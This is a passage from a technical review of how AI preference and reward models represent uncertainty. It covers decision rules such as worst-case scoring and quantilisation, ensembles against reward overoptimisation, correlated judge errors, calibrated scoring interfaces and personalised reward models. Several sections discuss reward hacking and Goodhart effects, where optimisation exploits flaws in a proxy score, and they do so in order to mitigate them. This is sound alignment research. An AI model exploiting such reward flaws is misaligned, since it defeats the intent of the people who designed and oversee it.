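If the true function has a weight of 60%, it is guaranteed at least a third of its maximum. Demski accepts that this is a worst case. Plausible candidates will usually agree on a lot, because they all fit the same evidence. But he worries that strong optimisation will push towards the unusual options on which they disagree.

The hope that uncertainty leads to hedging has a similar weakness. Suppose a system gives 50% to a utility function that counts paperclips and 50% to one that counts staples. Using all its resources for paperclips has an expected value of 0.5, and so does splitting them equally, so it has no reason to split. It could make objects that work as both, but if each takes more than twice the material of a paperclip, the system does better by making only paperclips or only staples. *When Goodharting Is Optimal* (2020)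 gives a starker example, in which a robot assigns 50.1% to a reward for each turn spent on a left-hand square and 49.9% to the same reward on the right. The left square is worth 0.501 a turn and the right 0.499, so the robot should stay on the left forever. The essay argues that this is optimal given what the robot was told, and that people who find it alarming have left out something they know about the rewards.

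Armstrong's second reply is that the danger below one half arises if utility rises in proportion to resources, whereas people's values have diminishing returns and steep losses when something important disappears. If each candidate's utility is instead the square root of its share of resources, an equal split between paperclips and staples has an expected value of 0.71, well above 0.5. A candidate with a weight of 10% would get 1.2% of the resources, but that is enough for 11% of its maximum utility. This argument works if the designers know the shape of people's values well enough to write it in. Demski agrees that such information helps but is reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources. Both leave open whether Goodhart's law can be completely overcome.

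Another possible answer, which a commenter on the essay argued at length, is that an uncertain system will ask about any plan that scores badly under some candidate. This is similar to Maxwell's proposal for diverse models. Demski replied that each question is worth less than the last, and that eventually no available evidence may separate the remaining candidates. The system would then optimise whatever mixture was left. *AISC team report* gives a different argument for a similar view. If the system's probabilities only approximate the ideal ones, its expected value is itself a proxy, and maximising it brings back Goodhart's law one level up. The team hopes that the gap between proxy and target is smaller at that level, but doesn't expect a further layer of probabilities to help.

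### Rules that use the distribution

Demski's objections apply mainly to systems that maximise expected value. Other decision rules use the same distribution more cautiously. Suppose nobody is available to ask, and a system can either do nothing, which is worth 0, or take the action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The action's value has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12.

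| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4, so act | The probabilities and the utilities are right |
| Lower confidence bound (mean minus half a standard deviation) | −2, so do nothing | A wide spread is a sign of likely error |
| Worst case | −20, so do nothing | At least one candidate doesn't overrate the action, and none is absurd |
| Quantilisation | Choose at random among the best ordinary actions | Ordinary actions are fairly safe |

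The worst-case rule needs a weaker condition than realizability. As the same commenter pointed out, the set can omit the true preferences as long as some candidate vetoes every action that the true preferences would veto. A broader set is more likely to meet this condition, but it is also more likely to contain an unreasonable candidate that vetoes everything useful.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the worst case and a penalty on variance are all versions of one formula. An imaginary adversary may shift the distribution of rewards r towards low values, at a price k for moving away from the original. The resulting score is

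−k × ln(average of exp(−r/k))

When k is very large, the adversary can't change the distribution, so the score is the mean. As k approaches zero, the score becomes the lowest reward in the distribution. If the distribution is a bell curve, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2k. Dorka's risk-averse score ranks answers the same way.

When reward models' scores form two peaks, a variance penalty can push an answer's score below what any of the models gave it. Suppose eight reward models score an answer at 5 and two score it at 1, so the mean is 4.2 and the variance is 2.56. With k at 0.25, the formula gives 1.4, while the variance penalty gives 4.2 − 5.12 = −0.92, which is below the lowest model's score of 1. Hahami and colleagues describe the same fault in their own ten-model example. A designer who trains a model to show two peaks and then applies a variance penalty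 loses the information that the second peak was supposed to provide.

A full distribution makes caution possible, but whether a system is cautious depends on its decision rule. In their other derivation, designers treat reward as evidence that an answer is optimal and average over the uncertainty by Bayes' rule. The minus signs in the formula then disappear, and uncertainty raises the score. With k at 1, the divided answer gets 4.8 under this version and 2.5 under the cautious one, from identical predictions.

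*Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes robotic systems built to use a cautious rule from the start. They use Bayesian reward inference to calculate probabilities for many reward functions from a small number of human comparisons between demonstrations. Brown's method takes a few minutes on visual tasks that would have taken earlier methods days. A risk-averse algorithm then looks for behaviour that does acceptably under several competing reward functions, without first selecting one as correct. The robot asks for more input when the uncertainty is too great.

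### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation for cases where the score omits something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades people make. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top share q, weighted by how common each action is.

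With q at 10%, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one trade in a million would cause a crash and also has the highest score. A maximiser would pick it every time, while the quantiliser would pick it at most once in 100,000. For any kind of unmeasured harm, the quantiliser's trades do at most ten times as much on average as ordinary trades. *When to use quantilization* explains why, once designers cap how much more likely any action may become, choosing from the top of the ranking gets the highest score the cap allows.

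The guarantee depends on the base distribution. Ten times the harm of ordinary trades could still be too much, and an excellent action that people almost never take will remain rare. The cap also weakens over a series of choices. A system that quantilises ten decisions separately, each at 10%, could make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

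Quantilisation needs only a ranking of actions, so a preference model that gives each action a single score is enough. Designers with a full distribution could use it to set q, allowing more optimisation when the preferences are more certain. Demski finds this appealing, and doubts that an imperfect description of the uncertainty ever justifies unlimited optimisation.

### Tests under optimisation

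Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested some of these rules on language models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for people's true preferences and labelled pairs of answers with it. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, each with a different random seed, and used the smaller models' scores to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers.

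Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty. When used to search for high-scoring answers, all three beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% on the true score with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score still eventually fell as the search went on if the mean was used, but not with the other two rules. When the language model was instead trained by reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to stop the decline, and that penalty lowered performance.

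These results are encouraging, but five models give a poor estimate of variance. Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's typical error at about 71% of the true value. The penalty may also apply to the wrong kind of spread. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes lowering the reward both where an ensemble's predictions vary and where human annotators disagree. Lowering it makes sense where the variation in predictions reflects ignorance, but doing so merely because people disagree about an answer would push the system towards bland answers that nobody objects to.

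Errors that the models share are a more basic problem. Suppose an answer's true quality is 3 and four AI judges all add 2 points because it is long. Every judge scores it 5, just as they would if it deserved a 5. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that no calculation from the judges' scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Disagreement shows only the errors that differ between judges, and averaging already reduces those.

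If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In tests with real models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

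They also compared decision rules on 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each, and five judges chose one.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |

Averaged over all the judges, a panel of five beat a single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No rule was reliably better than the plain mean, but the test could easily have missed a real difference, because the small model solved only 3% of its attempts and often produced no correct answer to choose. The test also searched only 32 answers, compared with 12,500 in the work of Coste and colleagues. Under the assumptions of Afrin and Shihab, the winning score among K answers exceeds true quality by at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the panel's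 error. This limit is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 answers and 4.3 for 12,500, so cautious rules may have had less to correct. The gains from a lower confidence bound on the diffusion model were also small.

Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality. Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, but most questions about what people want do not. Afrin and Shihab tried two other AI models as outside checks. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to favour opposite answers. Even with checkable answers, Afrin and Shihab's guarantee for the chosen answer was too loose to be useful with the 80 pairs they had. They estimate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

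## What an interface to a preference model should return

A program can apply a cautious decision rule only if the preference model's interface returns information about the uncertainty in its scores. The interface is the part of a system that passes results to people and other programs, and it may return much less than the model has learned. The main model in *Diffusion Reward Models* draws 32 samples for an answer, each with values for 19 attributes, which makes 608 numbers. For ordinary scoring, its code averages over both the samples and the attributes and returns one number.

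A program can reduce a distribution to a point estimate at any time, but it can't recover the distribution from the point estimate. For example, ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 have the same mean, 2.6, as ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3.

### What each kind of output allows

| Return | For ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 | What its user can still do | What its user can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.6 | Rank answers by average rating | Detect disagreement or use a different summary |
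| Score with variance | 2.6 and 3.84 | Also use a lower confidence bound or abstain when the spread is wide | Tell two camps from one varied group |
| Quantiles | 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% | Also use the median or a low quantile, and notice large camps | Notice groups smaller than the gaps between quantiles |
| Samples | 5, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on | Estimate all of the above, or apply a new utility function to the ratings | Rely on seeing rare groups |
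| Verdict in words | "Most readers dislike it, but two in five love it" | Understand the split and explain it to someone else | Calculate anything precise |
| Clarifying question | "Is the poem for a child?" | Find out which camp this reader belongs to | Continue without a reply |

Samples are the most flexible of the first four, but they are still an approximation. If a group makes up 1% of users, a set of 32 samples has a 72% chance of missing it entirely.

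A clarifying question is the only output that can bring in new information, so asking first can be more useful than returning any single answer. But a question is useless to a program that scores a million answers overnight, because nobody is there to reply. One model can support several interfaces, so a designer could give samples to programs and a sentence or a question to people.

### Learning first and applying costs later

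Whoever receives a probability still has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Engineers could instead build that weighting into the training loss, so that the output already reflects it. In January 2026, Gans proved that, under certain conditions, training with a proper scoring rule and applying the weighting afterwards does at least as well as building it into the loss, for every decision that maximises expected utility.

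Suppose a chatbot uses a scorer that predicts whether an answer is acceptable. Showing an unacceptable answer carries a loss of 3, and withholding an acceptable one carries a loss of 1. If an answer is acceptable with probability q, the expected loss is 3(1 − q) for showing it and q for withholding it. The chatbot should therefore show answers with a q above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

Suppose a scorer trained with log loss gives half of the answers a 90% chance of being acceptable and the other half a 50% chance. A second scorer, trained with the costs in its loss, separates the halves less well. A quarter of the answers in each of its groups belong in the other, so the true chances are 80% in its upper group and 60% in its lower group.

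- With the first scorer, the chatbot shows the upper group at a cost of 0.3 per answer and withholds the lower at a cost of 0.5, for an average of 0.4.
- With the second, each group costs 0.6, so the average is 0.6.

If the chatbot is moved to a hospital and the loss from an unacceptable answer doubles to 6, the threshold rises to 86%. The first scorer's upper group still passes, and the average loss is 0.55. Neither of the second scorer's groups passes, so the chatbot withholds every answer, for an average loss of 0.7.

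Gans's proof explains why the second scorer would learn less.

1. For each action, the expected payoff is a straight line in q. The decision-maker picks the highest line at each q, so the best available payoff is a convex function of q. Moving probabilities further apart around the same average can therefore raise the average payoff but never lower it.
2. Let H(q) be the lowest average loss that a scorer can achieve when the probability is q. Let C be the cost of learning finer distinctions, which might come from regularisation or limited data. Training minimises the average of H(q) plus C.
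3. Building in the costs of mistakes changes H from H₀ to H₁. Gans assumes that H₁ − H₀ is convex, so the new loss gives the scorer less reward for finer distinctions. He calls this condition diminishing value of information.
4. Each scorer does at least as well as the other on its own training objective. Adding these two inequalities cancels C, and what remains is that the average of H₁ − H₀ is no higher for the second scorer than for the first. Because H₁ − H₀ is convex, the second scorer's probabilities can't be the more spread out.
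5. By the first step, the first scorer then does at least as well in every decision.

The proof also assumes that the outcome is binary and that one scorer's probabilities are a more spread-out version of the other's. The second assumption could fail if each scorer made finer distinctions in a different part of the range. Gans considers this assumption natural when a single setting, such as training time or model size, controls how much a scorer learns.

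Diminishing value of information is a more delicate condition than its name suggests. For log loss with a separate weight on each kind of error, it holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 0.5 meet it, but weights of 2 and 1 don't, although both pairs make one error twice as costly as the other. With weights of 2 and 1, the argument runs the other way, and the weighted scorer may learn more. The scale matters because doubling the whole loss has the same effect as halving the cost of learning. Gans acknowledges this and compares losses at a fixed scale. (By the same reasoning, he ranks log loss above the Brier score, because it gives more reward for fine distinctions.)

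The theorem gives a good reason to keep the costs separate when they might change, because a calibrated probability can be used with any costs. It doesn't show that weighted training always loses information. An engineer can convert a weighted score back into a probability, but only if the interface's documentation gives the weights and training hasn't merged cases that should be separate.

Gans applies the theorem to scorers like the chatbot's, which predict whether an answer is acceptable. Applying it to most other preference models extends his result. His appendix gives a version for any finite number of outcomes, which covers a rating from 1 to 5, but the assumption that the two scorers are comparable becomes much stronger. For a distribution over utility functions, the outcome would have to be which function is correct, which nobody observes. The theorem also doesn't cover decision rules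 that don't maximise expected utility, such as serving the worst-off group or using a lower confidence bound.

### When people can't use the extra information

The result reverses if people find the richer output too demanding. Gans cites Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), who studied radiologists given well-calibrated probabilities by an AI system. Many radiologists overrode the AI's confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements. Radiologists and the AI did so badly together that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases to just one or the other.

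In Gans's model, a user can ignore the scorer or spend attention on it. The model counts that attention as a loss proportional to the information the scorer provides, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome, measured in bits. In the original chatbot example, the first scorer provides 0.147 bits per answer and the second 0.035. A user who ignores both should withhold every answer, for an average loss of 0.7. The first scorer reduces that loss by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, before the loss from attention is counted.

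| Price of attention per bit | Net saving, first scorer | Net saving, second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.030 |
| 2.5 | 0, because the user ignores it | 0.013 |

When the price of attention reaches about 1.79, the second scorer becomes the better choice because the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. Above about 2.04, the user ignores the first scorer but still uses the second.

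This reversal occurs only if users can't effortlessly simplify the output themselves. Otherwise, they could turn the first scorer's output into the second's whenever they wanted, so the richer output could never be worse. Gans therefore concludes that designers can keep costs out of the training and put a simple interface in front of the model, such as a few risk categories or an explicit recommendation.

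This advice is sensible, but his measure of attention doesn't fully support it. The labels "show" and "withhold" would separate the first scorer's two groups perfectly, so they provide the same 0.147 bits as the percentages and would require the same attention. A person surely finds it easier to follow a label than to compare a percentage with a threshold, but the model omits that difference. The reversal also matters much less for programs, which can apply a threshold to a million probabilities with very little computation.

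Gans extends the argument to language models trained with RLHF, using a different proof. RLHF builds one set of priorities into the model that writes the answers. If users have other priorities, a system that chooses among the original model's answers after they are generated can do better. However, Gans compares RLHF with an idealised system that always finds the best answer and uses no resources to search. He concedes that RLHF may be better when there is time to generate only a few answers.

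### Keeping each user's scores together

Even a full distribution for every answer doesn't show which scores come from the same person, a problem that already affected the Gaussian heads. Suppose half of the users score answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, and the other half score A at 2 and B at 1. A program that treats the two answers' scores as independent considers four equally likely pairs:

| | B scores 4 | B scores 1 |
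|---|---|---|
| A scores 5 | A wins | A wins |
| A scores 2 | B wins | A wins |

It gives B a 25% chance of winning, even though every user prefers A. B wins only when a low score for A from one half of the users is paired with a high score for B from the other half.

A different population could produce the same two distributions. If half of the users score A at 5 and B at 1, and the rest score A at 2 and B at 4, then half of all users prefer B. The separate distributions therefore can't show whether the share of users who prefer B is 0%, 50% or something in between.

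A program that must choose one answer for everyone by average score can ignore the difference between the two populations, because A averages 3.5 and B averages 2.5 in both. The difference matters if the program can show both answers and let each user choose. Offering B as well as A adds nothing in the first population, where everyone picks A, but it raises the average score from 3.5 to 4.5 in the second, where some users prefer B.

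Even careful methods of comparing two distributions rely on assumptions about this missing information. Wang and colleagues list several methods for AI judges. One calculates the probability that a random score from A's distribution is higher than a random score from B's, which is 75% here. Another compares the distributions at each quantile, such as A's median with B's median. A is then ahead at every quantile, which is right for the first population but wrong for the second. The two methods were almost equally accurate on RewardBench with GPT-4o, at 87.8% and 87.9%, so a benchmark with one preferred answer per pair can't show which assumption is safer.

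Most published reward models with distributional outputs don't keep a user's scores for the two answers together. Distributional preference learning explicitly treats those scores as independent. Dorka's quantile model returns a separate, unlinked list of quantiles for each answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* also processes each answer separately and starts every sample from new random noise, so the seventh sample for A has no connection with the seventh for B. For the first population, that paper's measure of uncertainty would be 1 − |2 × 0.75 − 1| = 0.5, half the maximum, although everyone agrees about which answer is better. Each sample does contain all the attributes of one answer, so the model can represent whether the people who find an answer helpful also find it harmful.

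Each member of an ensemble scores every answer, so that member's scores for different answers stay together. But the members differ in their random starting weights or training data, and they don't represent different users.

An interface could solve the problem by returning scores in rows, with one row for each real or simulated user and one column for each answer. The first population would give the rows (5, 4) and (2, 1), and any program could detect that A scores higher in both. To produce such rows, the model needs a representation of the user that stays the same from one answer to the next.

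### Interfaces that take the user as an input

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, has such a representation. An encoder network takes a few comparisons made by the same person and returns a distribution over a hidden variable z, which stands for whatever distinguishes that person from others. A second network takes z and an answer and returns a score. Training rewards the networks for predicting the person's other comparisons and penalizes them for moving the distribution of z too far from a starting distribution shared across people. The only extra data the method needs is a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

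Because z is the same for every answer, each draw of z produces a complete row of scores. Poddar and colleagues point out that distributional preference learning can represent uncertainty about how people would score an answer but can't predict the score a particular user would give. They report that their reward models were 10–25% better than existing methods on language datasets with conflicting preferences.

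Comparisons don't fix the scale of anyone's scores. Poddar and colleagues found that the scores for different values of z could therefore differ vastly in scale, which made them hard to compare and harder to train on. They replace each score with the probability that this user would prefer the answer to others in the data, so all the scores lie between 0 and 1.

This is a Borda count for each user, so it also depends on which other answers are in the data and hides most differences in intensity. With one alternative, for example, a gap of 2 gives a score of 0.88 and a gap of 50 gives a score of almost 1.

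*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes users more simply, as mixtures of a few prototypes. The system learns the prototypes from everyone's data and gives each user weights that add up to 1. For a new user, it only has to learn the weights.

One test of PAL used summaries of Reddit posts, with one group of users who preferred longer summaries and another who preferred shorter ones. After 10 comparisons from each new user, the larger version of PAL predicted their choices with 91.6% accuracy, almost the same as the 92.8% for users in the training data. An earlier personalised method reached about 91% for users it had trained on but only 55% for new ones, no better than a method that ignored who the user was. The test was easy because users' preferences depended only on a summary's length. Real users may differ in many ways at once, and two prototypes may not be enough to describe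 them.

The two versions of PAL also differ in how they handle a new user, whose preferences are uncertain. In the first, each prototype is an ideal point, and a user's own ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues suggest starting a new user at the average of all existing users. If the prototypes were ideal lengths of 100 and 900 words, with average weights of 60% and 40%, the new user would start with an ideal of 420 words, which nobody wants. In the second version, a user's score is in effect an average of the prototypes' scores, so a new user's scores can still peak at both lengths.

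Neither version shows how uncertain its estimate of the user is. A weight of 60% on one prototype could mean that the user's tastes are mixed, or that the user's type is still uncertain. Variational preference learning can express the difference, because it returns a distribution over z that should narrow as the user makes more comparisons.

### Reading a judge's probabilities

When engineers use a language model as a judge, a text interface shows them only the model's written verdict. They can use the probabilities behind that verdict only if the provider exposes them.

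The mean of these probabilities usually identifies the better answer more accurately than the most likely verdict does, and it also comes closer to showing how divided people are. On MT-Bench, where several people judged many of the pairs, Wang and colleagues found that using the mean instead of the most likely score reduced the squared error against the average human judgement from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting a measure of downside risk from each score before comparing them raised accuracy on RewardBench very slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

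Engineers can ask the judge directly which answer is better, instead of reconstructing the comparison from two separate distributions. The probability the judge gives to "A" then estimates A's win rate. Wang and colleagues asked twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. With GPT-4o, this was 90.5% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 88.0% for scoring the answers separately. With Llama, it was at most 74.2% accurate, compared with 79.3% for separate scoring. The researchers suggest that direct comparison requires a more capable judge.

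A designer who asks for a score must also choose its range, such as 1 to 10, and this choice affects the rankings as well as their precision. *JudgeMoE* (Liu et al., October 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each range was the best in at least one combination.

Liu and colleagues also built a system that combines the distributions of six small judges. A small network weights the judges separately for each answer. The system then takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each score, rescales them to add up to 100%, and returns the expected score. Across 10 test conditions, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human ratings, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, and the system's advantage over it could have been due to chance. With six more conditions,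 the average gain over the best single judge was 0.039. This is stronger evidence, although some of the conditions share data.

Combining whole distributions in this way can still remove disagreement. Suppose one judge gives 59% to a score of 1, 40% to a 3 and 1% to a 5, and a second judge gives the same percentages in reverse. Their simple average gives 40% to a 3 and 30% to each extreme. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives 72% to a 3, and the sharpening that Liu and colleagues apply raises this to 84%. The geometric mean favors the 3 because either judge can nearly rule out a score by giving it a probability close to zero. That is reasonable if the judges are imperfect measures of one correct score. If they stand for people with different tastes, it makes them appear to agree when they don't.

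### Programming by example

Interfaces also determine how people tell a system what they want. In their 2020 exchange, Wentworth called programming by example a bad interface. He used the term for the usual setup in supervised learning, in which people supply inputs with the correct outputs and the system learns to predict outputs for new inputs. Preference comparisons are also programming by example, since each one is an example of a choice.

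Wentworth argued that good interfaces are scarce, and that the valuable problems are those people can't easily express as examples, since supervised learning already serves the rest. He counted human values among these problems because it is hard to point to the right thing inside a model.

Maxwell answered that this took too narrow a view of what examples can express. If a system could learn to turn a project's README (a description of what a program does) into working code, it would automate most software development. A large collection of such pairs would come close to defining "do what I mean". Wentworth replied that the waterfall model of software development works this way. Programmers implement a customer's specification in one step, without feedback, and most developers agree that this goes badly. Maxwell blamed the cost of programmers. Customers often don't know what they want until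 they see it, but if a program costs nothing to generate, they can look at the result, edit the README and try again.

Maxwell's reply is persuasive when people can see what is wrong with a result. Someone who wanted 100 words and receives 900 will notice at once. His reply is much weaker when the fault is hidden, as with the medical answer that left out a warning, because most users would have no reason to ask for another version. It also changes the interface he was defending, since a system that lets users revise a description after seeing the result is getting feedback in words as well as examples.

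Examples can also be an inefficient way to express a simple preference. PAL's new users made 10 comparisons to show that they liked short summaries or long ones, which they could have said in a word. Comparisons are more useful for preferences that people can recognise but can't easily describe, such as a taste for one style of poem. An interface that accepts both descriptions and comparisons would let users describe the preferences they can put into words and show the rest through their choices. It could also ask users a question when their descriptions and choices conflict.
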